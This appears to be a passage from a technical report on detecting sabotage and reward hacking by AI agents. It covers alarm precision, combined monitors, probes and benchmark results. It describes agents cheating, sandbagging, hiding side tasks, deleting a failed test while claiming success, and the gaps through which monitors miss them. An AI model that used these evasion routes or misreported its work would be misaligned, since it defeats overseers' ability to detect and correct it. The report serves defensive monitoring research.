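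A low precision may also be acceptable. Suppose that reviewing an alarm costs $20 and that catching a sabotaged load in time saves $100,000 (both figures are invented). Reviewing is worthwhile whenever the precision is above 0.02%. At the judge's precision of 0.17%, the operator would spend about $12,000 on reviews for each sabotaged load among the alarms, far less than the $100,000 saved. The calculation changes if every alarm stops the agent, because the judge would interrupt 5,600 honest sessions, and an interruption may cost much more than a review.

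Most operators can review only a fixed number of transcripts, so the order of the queue matters more than the number of alarms. Suppose an operator can read 100. Picking them at random from the judge's 5,600 alarms would give about a one-in-six chance of including a real case. With the bell-curve monitor whose AUROC is 0.98, the 100 highest-scoring transcripts would include four or five of the ten sabotaged sessions. More than 95% of the reviewed transcripts would still be honest, but the operator would catch nearly half the sabotage by reading one session in a thousand. Developers comparing monitors for this purpose should therefore report recall at the review budget, which for 100 transcripts means a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

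### Adding a second check

Another way to use a weak alarm is to follow it with a different test, such as the earlier one on records known to be valid. Every sabotaged session fails that test, as do 1% of honest sessions. Running it on all 100,000 sessions might be too expensive, but after the judge's screening only about 5,600 need it.

If the two checks make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. The judge contributes 17 and the test 100, so the odds that a session failing both is sabotage are

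(1/9,999) × 17 × 100 ≈ 0.17,

which is a precision of about 15%. Of the 5,599 false alarms, the test keeps 1%, or 56.

Independence means that an honest session flagged by the judge is no more likely to fail the test than any other honest session. That is doubtful here, because the judge should find code that drops valid records suspicious. About 1,000 honest sessions contain this mistake. If the judge flags all of them, the test removes the other 4,600 false alarms but leaves these 1,000.

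| Procedure | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 9.5 | 5,599 | 0.17% |
| Judge and test, independent errors | 9.5 | 56 | 15% |
| Judge and test, judge flags every honest mistake | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The test is useful even in the last row, because it reduces the work by more than 80% and the remaining false alarms are faults that someone should fix. But multiplying the error rates would overstate the precision about fifteen-fold. An operator can measure this overstatement by running the test on two samples of honest sessions, one that the judge flagged and one that it did not. A second language model that flags the same unusual code as the first would have the same weakness.

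It also matters which cases the first stage passes to the second. StepShield includes a two-stage monitor in which text patterns classify the high-confidence cases and only the uncertain ones go to the judge. It had a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 44%, far worse than the judge alone, because the patterns' high-confidence mistakes never reached the judge.

Kim and colleagues had more success with the same arrangement. A program that compares references with databases settled the clear cases, and a language model with search tools examined the rest. The best version caught 99.0% of invented references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. If 2% of references were invented, about 35% of those it flagged would be invented. They treat this result as an upper bound, because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

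### Pooling evidence across sessions

A single alarm means almost nothing, but an operator can also wait for several alarms about the same agent. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is a saboteur and corrupts every load. The judge would flag all of its first four sessions 83% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, it would flag all four sessions for only about one honest agent in 100,000. An agent flagged in all four sessions would then have about an 89% chance of being a saboteur.

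The weak point is again the assumption that false alarms are independent. An honest agent that handles an unusual data source may trigger the judge every time. If even one honest agent in 1,000 does so, the probability of sabotage falls from 89% to about 8%. Comparing the agent with others that work on the same source would help identify such cases.

Waiting also lets the saboteur corrupt three more loads before the operator acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this tradeoff as a choice of "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms when attackers are rare. A sensible compromise might be to respond to the first alarm with something easy and reversible, such as keeping a copy of the old table, and to investigate fully only after repeated alarms.

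### Sabotage that nobody flagged

An operator who reviews every alarm learns the monitor's precision but not its recall. If the reviews confirm seven cases of sabotage, the monitor may have caught seven out of ten or seven out of 700. The alarms don't show which is true, and if a monitor raises few alarms because it misses nearly everything, the low count will look reassuring. To estimate how much the monitor misses, someone has to read sessions it did not flag.

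If a share r of the unflagged sessions are sabotage, the probability that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1 in 10,000, this falls to 50% at about 6,900 sessions and to 5% at about 30,000. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to read about 30,000 unflagged transcripts and find no sabotage. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours. If the readers missed 30% of the sabotage cases, they would have to read about 43,000 transcripts. Estimating the rate to within about 50% either way would take roughly 15 confirmed cases, or 150,000 transcripts at that rate.

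Sampling more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold can reduce the number that need reviewing. Each case found is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one from a group sampled at 1% counts as about a hundred. This works well if most of the missed sabotage scored fairly high. If it scored no higher than ordinary sessions, it falls in the thinly sampled group, and the estimate will usually be zero but occasionally very large.

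Planting known cases takes much less work. Evans and colleagues measured what radiologists missed by adding 50 cancer cases to their normal work, and an operator could similarly add sabotaged transcripts to the monitor's input. Fifty planted cases would estimate the monitor's recall to within about 14 percentage points, but only for the kinds of sabotage the operator thought to plant. Random sampling can pick up any kind of sabotage, but readers can recognise it only if it leaves some trace in the transcript.

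## What monitors have caught in agents' records

The 95% recall used in the earlier calculations came from StepShield, where most of the misconduct is fairly obvious. Researchers have also tested prompted judges on cheating, deliberate underperformance, hidden side tasks and, in a few cases, sabotage. Recall tends to fall as the misbehaviour gets harder to see. Almost none of the cases come from agents that set out to do harm without being told to.

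### Cheating on tests

METR built MALT because it had begun to use monitors to check its own evaluations and had no labelled cases to test them on. The collection has 103 transcripts of unprompted reward hacking, in which an agent tried to bypass or ignore the constraints of its task. METR's monitor reads a long transcript in chunks, with the first five messages included in every chunk, and gives a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best AUROC was 0.96, and the best recall was 87% at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR chose 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

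The 87% is probably too high for cheating in general. METR found the cases through unusual scores, searches for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and some automated classification. People then reviewed each one. Cheating that all of these methods missed is not in the test, and it would probably be harder for a monitor to catch too.

Even so, the monitors missed some obvious cases. One agent was supposed to speed up a program but instead altered the clock that the scoring software read. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Code that changes the clock is not typical text, so a preference for familiar text is a poor explanation for this miss. Most monitors also gave almost only 0s and 10s, which limits the choice of threshold. If 3% of honest transcripts score 10, no threshold below 10 can bring the false-positive rate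 under 3%.

Finding the exact act in a long record is harder. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave monitors 169 transcripts of agents doing AI research and asked which commands were cheating. The median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, counted over commands) of 65 out of 100. Every transcript contains cheating, so the test can't measure how often monitors wrongly flag honest sessions. In 128 of the transcripts, a language model had inserted the cheating into an honest session. GPT-5.6 Sol found the other 41, and humans checked them, so this group includes only cheating that a model could already find.

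### Cheating or honest failure

An agent's score can exceed its real progress because it cheated or because it made mistakes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests whether monitors can tell the difference. An agent had to match four orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete. Kezendirane replayed every session to look for these two actions, then undid them to see whether they had inflated the score. The 60 sessions by a small Llama agent included 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes.

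With one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B caught 4 of the 14 cheating attempts and flagged none of the honest failures. With another, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. When both models used the same prompt and inputs, the AUROC for separating cheating from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80 for Gemini and 0.64 for Llama. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 14 cheating attempts, and the 95% interval for Gemini is 0.66 to 0.93. A two-rule program caught all 14 with one false alarm, but it checks for the same two actions that define the labels.

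Extra evidence did not always help. When Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, Llama's false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 with one prompt, and Gemini's recall fell with both prompts. Evidently, information these models did not need still affected their judgments.

The results were quite different for a kind of cheating that no prompt named, in which the agent raised its completion rate by adding and completing orders that were not part of the task. Gemini flagged none of 25 such sessions, although it mentioned the extra work in most of its explanations and one of its prompts defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without corresponding progress. Llama flagged all 25, but its explanations described things the agent had not done, such as removing required orders. Kezendirane accepts that such a monitor may still be useful as an alarm,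 but a reviewer could not trust its reasons. All 25 sessions follow one script, so they amount to little more than a single test case.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR looked for it in existing transcripts and found no severe cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, sabotage its task or refuse on a pretext. The agent's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have revealed that it was a test. METR therefore used Claude Sonnet 4 to edit the reasoning, changing phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

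The best AUROC was 0.91, and the best recall was 78% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Hiding the agent's reasoning clearly made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for cheating, although few of the cheating transcripts had visible reasoning. METR attributes this to cheating leaving evidence in the agent's code, whereas some kinds of sandbagging may leave none outside the reasoning. Some of the edited reasoning is close to a confession, and a monitor that finds such a passage does not have to judge whether a mistake was deliberate. METR expects that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a single transcript, and suggests comparing an agent's performance across many tasks.

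### A second task hidden in the first

In tests that METR published in January 2026, an agent had to do a main task and also complete a side task without alerting a monitor. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript but not the instructions for the side task. The six main tasks ranged from looking up an election result to a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks included counting odd numbers, copying a line of text to a file and installing software with a known vulnerability. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task.

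On average, the monitors caught GPT-5 in 52% of runs when its reasoning was hidden and 80% when it was visible. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 72% and 78%. The difference may be smaller because the monitors saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning. METR originally reported a much larger effect of showing GPT-5's reasoning and corrected the figures in July 2026. The rates cover only runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor could process the transcript.

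The thresholds are uncertain because the 5% cutoff depends on about six of the roughly 120 innocent runs. For some pairs of agent and monitor, the 95% interval was about 50 percentage points wide. Agents also seldom tried hard to avoid notice, so the catch rates may not hold for agents that do.

### Agents in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by Transluce, a research organisation, of about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language-model judge checked whether agents oversold their work, such as by declaring an incomplete task done, or weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

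| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe weakening of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The rate of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to SWE-chat, and the rate over both sources is about 1.1%. These figures are the share of sessions that the judge flagged, and they don't show how many cases it missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds for this reason.

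The table shows a severe verdict for weakening oversight in at most one of Transluce's 3,671 sessions, so the judge's false-positive rate on that kind of work is probably below 0.15%. The rate measured in StepShield was much higher, at 5.6%. However, the lower rate covers only severe verdicts, and Zhang refined the judge's instructions specifically to avoid false alarms in severe cases. A stricter definition usually lowers recall, and the judge might do worse on the more varied sessions in SWE-chat.

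Very low recall can also have causes outside the model. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages and compared the agent's automatic quality check with a full human review. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed. In typical defects, the agent mishandled a customer's confirmation or listed items that were not in the cart.

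A language model judged every conversation, but the automatic check did not use its scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because the only categories on its form were intent, brand voice and personalisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the failure lay in how the system recorded and used the judge's observations.

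That conclusion would be stronger if they had measured how many of the notes were correct. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. At least one reader found a defect in 20% of the sample, compared with the 57% of conversations in which the judge reported a suspected bug. The readers probably missed some defects, but the judge may also have raised many false alarms.

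### Deliberate sabotage

Natural cases of deliberate sabotage are very rare. AISI found no unprompted sabotage in any model it tested for this. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of simulated sessions, often through overeagerness. Sabotage fell close to zero when the simulations were more realistic and did not nudge the model to misbehave. This is reassuring about the models, but it means researchers have to stage nearly all the sabotage they use to test monitors.

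On *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (April 2026), a test of deliberate sabotage, the best AUROC was about 0.77. Plain errors were easier to find than questionable design choices. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 would mean recall of about 27% at a 5% false-positive rate and about 10% at a 1% rate. The best monitors on MALT had much higher recall, at 78% and 87%.

An audit gives investigators more evidence than a single transcript, because they can test the same model on many tasks before its release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave auditors five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work but not to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated one correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. The automated auditor's own scores and summary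 exposed only one saboteur. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into overall scores and a report.

### How far the figures can be compared

The table includes R/F, the likelihood ratio of an alarm. METR's first two rows give the best result, and its last two give the average over all monitors, including some old and weak ones.

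| Test | Origin of the cases | Recall | False-positive rate | R/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, cheating | Unprompted | 87% | 5% | 17 |
| METR, underperformance | Mostly prompted | 78% | 5% | 16 |
| METR, side tasks, GPT-5's reasoning hidden | Prompted | 52% | 5% | 10 |
| METR, side tasks, GPT-5's reasoning visible | Prompted | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Kezendirane, Gemini | Unprompted | 64% | 2% | 28 |

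Kezendirane's ratio is the highest, but it depends on a single false alarm in 44 honest sessions. In METR's tests, R/F can't exceed 20 even for a monitor with perfect recall, because the false-positive rate is fixed at 5%. In the pipeline, a ratio of 20 gives a precision of about 0.2%. These tests therefore don't show whether any of the monitors would be precise enough for rare sabotage. METR says there is significant room for improvement where an operator can accept very few false positives.

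Definitions of misbehaviour also differ. MALT counts an attempt to cheat even if it fails, while Transluce's main figures cover only severe cases. Most of the ordering agent's defects were presumably honest mistakes, and many of METR's side tasks would harm nobody. In the prompted tests, recall measures how well a monitor finds the behaviour researchers thought to ask for, but an agent with its own reasons for sabotage might go about it differently.

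### What the missed cases have in common

In many of these tests, the monitor described the act but did not treat it as misconduct. METR found this relatively common. GPT-4o, for example, recorded that an agent had downloaded and run a program for finding security holes, but decided this could be part of the agent's assigned task of extracting a secret phrase from another model. Gemini's explanations of the extra orders in Kezendirane's test show the same pattern.

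*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 transcripts for each judge by hand. When the judges missed cheating, they tended to call it an engineering weakness, even with a more explicit prompt. They also relied too much on the agent's account of its own work, or on signs in the transcript that the user was satisfied. Misses of this second kind resemble the false successes that Advani studied.

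To recognise such acts as misconduct, a monitor needs information about what the task's owner wanted and what an honest agent would normally do. In the pipeline, for example, a monitor without information about which customer records are valid has little basis for flagging a filter as too strict. Comparing sessions can provide some of this information. According to Kezendirane, the best judge in the benchmark on contrastive analysis detected 63% of the cheating when it could compare transcripts and 45% when it couldn't.

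Other misses happened because the transcript contained almost no evidence, a problem that limits every detector, however it was trained. In some of METR's side tasks, the agent could work out the answer in its hidden reasoning and then only had to write a number or a few words in a notes file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably catch this.

An agent may also leave its choices out of its report. In one session that Transluce examined, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion. A monitor that read only the closing summary could not have known about the deletion, but one that read the whole record could compare the summary with the reasoning.

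Missing context, thin evidence and undisclosed choices would also hinder a human reviewer, and none of them depends on likelihood training. Premise 3 predicts that monitors miss sabotage most often when its text is familiar. None of these studies reports the perplexity of the transcripts that monitors missed, so they can't rule this out. But some of the misses, such as the altered clock and the security program, involved rather unusual actions.

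The monitors' tendency to excuse what they see might still come from the bias towards common answers that McCoy and colleagues found. If that bias were equal on every transcript, it would matter little, because METR sets thresholds from innocent runs, which already corrects for it. But an equal bias doesn't explain Gemini's failure on the extra orders. With one prompt, it flagged 7 of 25 honest sessions and none of the 25 cheating ones, so any threshold low enough to catch the cheating would also have raised at least seven false alarms.

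### Whether stronger monitors did better

In METR's side-task tests, monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks. A model's time horizon is METR's measure of its capability, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The result is evidence against a fixed limit set by likelihood training, because more capable models trained in the same way should run into that limit too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes overlooked obvious actions, while GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run of the longer and clearer side tasks. Most of the runs GPT-5 missed were ones that METR thinks people would also find difficult, but it sometimes too readily excused odd behaviour that a person would probably question.

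GPT-5 was also the best monitor on MALT. This ranking is a less reliable measure of capability, because METR used the same prompt for every model and suspects that it suited the Claude models badly. METR expects better prompts, fine-tuning and more capable monitors to remove many of the misses. Kezendirane's comparison uses the same prompt and inputs for each monitor, but it has only two main monitors, which differ in size, design and training data.

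These results are evidence against the strong form of the argument, that likelihood training prevents a model from becoming a good monitor. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it does some harm, because more capable models have usually had more reinforcement learning as well as more pretraining, and the reinforcement learning may have corrected a weakness that pretraining caused. More capable models also still have difficulty with some tests. Claude Opus 5 was far from perfect at locating cheating, even in transcripts that all contained some, and Gemini did worse than the much weaker Llama on the unfamiliar kind of cheating. The tests also contain little sabotage that closely resembles an honest mistake, where capability should help least.

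Agents are improving too. In METR's tests with hidden reasoning, more capable agents completed more side tasks without detection, and the share that went uncaught rose with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. Improving a monitor therefore helps little if the agents it watches have improved just as much. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

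## Specialised detectors and combinations of monitors

A developer who finds prompted judges too weak can train a detector on labelled transcripts, read the agent's internal activations, combine several monitors, or search many transcripts together. These options still involve likelihood training, since training a classifier usually means raising the probability it assigns to the correct label. They differ from a single prompted judge mainly in the evidence they use and their training examples.

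### Detectors that learned the benchmark

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests how well trained detectors carry over to new data. A hijacked agent has followed instructions that an attacker planted in an email, web page or other tool result. Hijacking differs from sabotage that an agent commits of its own accord because the record includes the attacker's text and the agent's actions often have little to do with the user's request.

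Five detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and tested on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, of which 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were benign. For comparison, the same designs were also trained on some AgentDojo user tasks and tested on others. AlignmentCheck, a prompted judge released by Meta, was not trained on either collection. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tool results, and classifies whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set.

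| What the detector uses | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained there |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features of behaviour, such as number of steps | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| The same features and counts of each tool | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| The same features and the order of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| A numerical summary of each step's text | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.520 | 0.996 |

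After training on AgentDrift, every detector performed close to chance. AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as its model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The word-based detector shows that wording alone can separate hijacked sessions from benign ones in these datasets. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones, and many other words differ in the same way because each category of session came from its own template. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no benign ones. They also appear in 95% of the sessions where the attack failed, so a detector that relies on them mostly detects attempted attacks, and a saboteur in the pipeline would leave no such phrases.

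This result fits poorly with the claim that likelihood training is the problem. The general language model, trained mostly on ordinary text, handled the unfamiliar data, while the detectors built for the task did not. However, Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so the judge's scores may be somewhat inflated. A hijacked agent that sends money to a stranger is also easier to recognise from the user's request than an agent that writes a slightly too strict filter.

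Good ranking did not make the alarms usable. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision at an attack rate of 2%, with thresholds fixed beforehand.

| Detector | Tested on | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and tool counts | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 0.076 |
| Behaviour and order of tools | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
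| Judge with Llama | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 0.096 |
| Judge with Claude | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Judge with Claude | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 0.054 |

The Claude and Llama versions of the judge rank AgentDojo sessions about equally well, but an operator using Llama would get more than three times as many false alarms for each true alarm. Even the Claude version's precision on AgentDojo would fall to about 0.2% at the pipeline's base rate of 0.01%.

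Precision also depends on which honest sessions are in the test. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", honest sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. At a 2% attack rate, the detector in the table's first row had a precision of 0.117 against ordinary honest sessions alone and 0.039 against hard negatives alone. In a test for subtle sabotage, the hard negatives would be sessions with honest bugs.

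New tools caused another problem. When Abbasi and colleagues kept one subject area and all its tools out of the training data, the AUROC of the detector that used tool order fell from 0.92–0.97 to 0.64–0.74. The detector represented every unknown tool with a single token that had never appeared in training, so its response to that token was more or less arbitrary. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the token during training raised the AUROC to 0.75–0.87. A company that regularly gives its agents new tools would need a precaution of this kind.

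### Training on easy cases

Since real cases of subtle sabotage are scarce, a developer might train a monitor on misbehaviour that is easy to collect and hope that it learns to recognise other kinds. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tests this. It first prompts 22 models to judge 3,010 items, half of them misbehaviour, and finds that models with fewer misses tend to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). It then fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 examples of unsafe answers, insecure code and reasoning swayed by misleading hints. The training data contain no specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task or how the task is scored.

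| Test material | Missed, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (in training) | 59%, 0% | 29%, 2% |
| Reasoning swayed by hints (in training) | 62%, 17% | 6%, 25% |
| Specification gaming in code (not in training) | 49%, 70% | 35%, 7% |
| Specification gaming in answers (not in training) | 33%, 35% | 11%, 2% |

The training seems to have taught the monitor something useful about specification gaming, although it still missed most cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* treats the rise in the miss rate from 49% to 70% as a failure to generalise, but false alarms on the same test fell from 35% to 7%, so the model had become more reluctant to flag anything. If its suspicion scores followed bell curves of equal width, AUROC would have risen from about 0.61 to 0.75, and at a 7% false-positive rate the original model would have missed about 86% of cases, compared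 with 70% after training.

Training on insecure code alone did not have this benefit. The miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%, with a false alarm rate of 6%. The original model would perform about the same with a stricter threshold. The variety of the training data may therefore have mattered more than its amount.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of procedural errors. They took about 32,000 correct sessions and made a faulty copy of each by inserting a mistake, a pointless detour or a reason to stop that the agent ignores, then had a language model write the rest of the session. This gave them the exact position of every error without manual labelling. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to output a verdict and the faulty step, using the standard next-token loss for language models.

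Recall rose from 69.0% to 82.5%. Accuracy in locating the error rose much more, from 5.5% to 53.8%, counting only cases where the model gave the right step and roughly the right description. An untrained model twice the size was no better than the untrained small one. Next-token training on suitable examples can evidently produce a much better detector, so the objective itself is probably not the obstacle.

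The detector also handled a new subject area, tasks in simulated physical environments. Its F1 score there was 83.1 without training on such tasks and 83.8 with it, compared with 70.9 for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues made the errors in every subject area by the same procedure, so the detector had to find familiar kinds of faults in new tasks, which is easier than finding new kinds of faults. That limits the comparison with Abbasi and colleagues, whose transfer results look far worse. Half the test sessions were faulty, so the reported precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of roughly 17%. In the pipeline, that would mean about 17,000 false alarms per 100,000 sessions.

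### Reading the agent's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In the simplest kind, which *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes as a logistic regression on the model's running internal representation, the probability of misbehaviour is

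p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations at one layer and token, and w and b are weights learned from labelled examples. The agent has already computed h, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are calculated from the agent's input, so a monitor with the entire input and unlimited computation could do at least as well without them. Real monitors have neither, and activations can also reflect how training shaped the agent, which a monitor may not otherwise know.

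*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two models trained to pursue different hidden goals and to deny having them. Both models denied the same goal, so one was lying and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. If deliberate and accidental filters in the pipeline differed in this way, a probe could distinguish sessions that no reader of the transcript could tell apart. This would work only if the agent represented its intention in a form that the probe had learned to recognise, and nobody has tested this for sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

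The same probes did well on staged sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model's last answer contained a statement it had reason to believe false, then tested them on agents with a secret side task. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" (or a more specific one) and measured how much the probe's score differed between the answers "Yes" and "No". On the SHADE-Arena and BashArena task sets, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and the best text monitors 0.977 and 0.976. The gap matters more at a low false-positive rate, and there it was much wider. At a rate of 1%, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did.

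Several features of the test favoured the probes. The text monitors could not see the instructions for the side task, whereas the agent's activations could carry information from them. Steps before the side task began counted as innocent, so detecting the instructions alone would not have been enough, but an agent that sabotages unprompted has no such instructions to detect. The strongest commercial models also did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. Finally, the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the prompted judges were not. *Pre-Crime for Agents* controls for this by training a text classifier on the same labels as its probe.

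The false-positive rate here is per step, so with independent errors a rate of 1% would flag 87% of honest sessions of 200 steps.

Other recent results show how little a probe's AUROC says about its recall at a low false-positive rate.

| Source | What the probe detects | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) | Deception, repeating an earlier study | 0.963 | 87% at 1% false positives |
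| *AgentDecept* (2026) | Falsification by agents under pressure | 0.979 | 57% at 2%, 19% at 1% |
| Gao | Hijacks about to succeed | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases, threshold set for 5% |

The tests differ too much to rank the probes, but the probe with the highest AUROC caught less than a quarter as much at a 1% false-alarm rate as the one just above it in the table. Gao also found that thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19 to 20% on new cases. Probes did substantially improve detection at low false-alarm rates in two of his four settings, so he does not conclude that they fail in general.

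A probe may need only a few real positive examples for training. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but using generated examples to increase the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text. Spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for complex misbehaviour.

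Probes can also fail when the data change. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026), probes transferred better across ten datasets when they used only activation directions associated with harmful and harmless characters. Hollinsworth and colleagues improved transfer with more data, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising at 153,000 examples.

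### Combining monitors that make mistakes

Suppose two monitors each miss 30% of sabotage. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If the monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6% of sabotage attempts. The second monitor then catches 28% of the first one's misses, instead of the 70% it would catch if their misses were independent.

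Investigating whenever either of two monitors raises an alarm also increases false alarms. If each monitor has a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The operator could instead investigate only when both monitors raise an alarm. The table applies the same correlation to misses and false alarms.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall ÷ false-positive rate |
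|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Either flags, independent errors | 91% | 9.75% | 9 |
| Either flags, correlation 0.6 | 78.4% | 6.9% | 11 |
| Both flag, independent errors | 49% | 0.25% | 196 |
| Both flag, correlation 0.6 | 61.6% | 3.1% | 20 |

For rare sabotage, the last column determines precision. Requiring both monitors to agree improves it fourteenfold if their errors are independent, but by less than 50% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

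Averaging the monitors' scores usually works better than counting their flags. If scores follow bell curves and each monitor has 70% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, averaging two monitors raises recall at that same rate to 92% if their noise is independent, and to 78% if it correlates at 0.6. Adding more monitors with that correlation can't raise recall above 88%, which is still less than two independent monitors achieve.

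### How similar the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. This suggests that an operator cannot get independent errors simply by buying good models from different companies.

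*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agent might therefore be too lenient towards it.

These percentages cannot replace the 0.6 in the calculation above. A monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict, so two monitors that are both wrong about a session always give the same wrong answer. The operator needs to know how often they are wrong together. A suitable measure, which Goel and colleagues extended for their own study, compares the observed agreement in being right or wrong with the agreement expected by chance:

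(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

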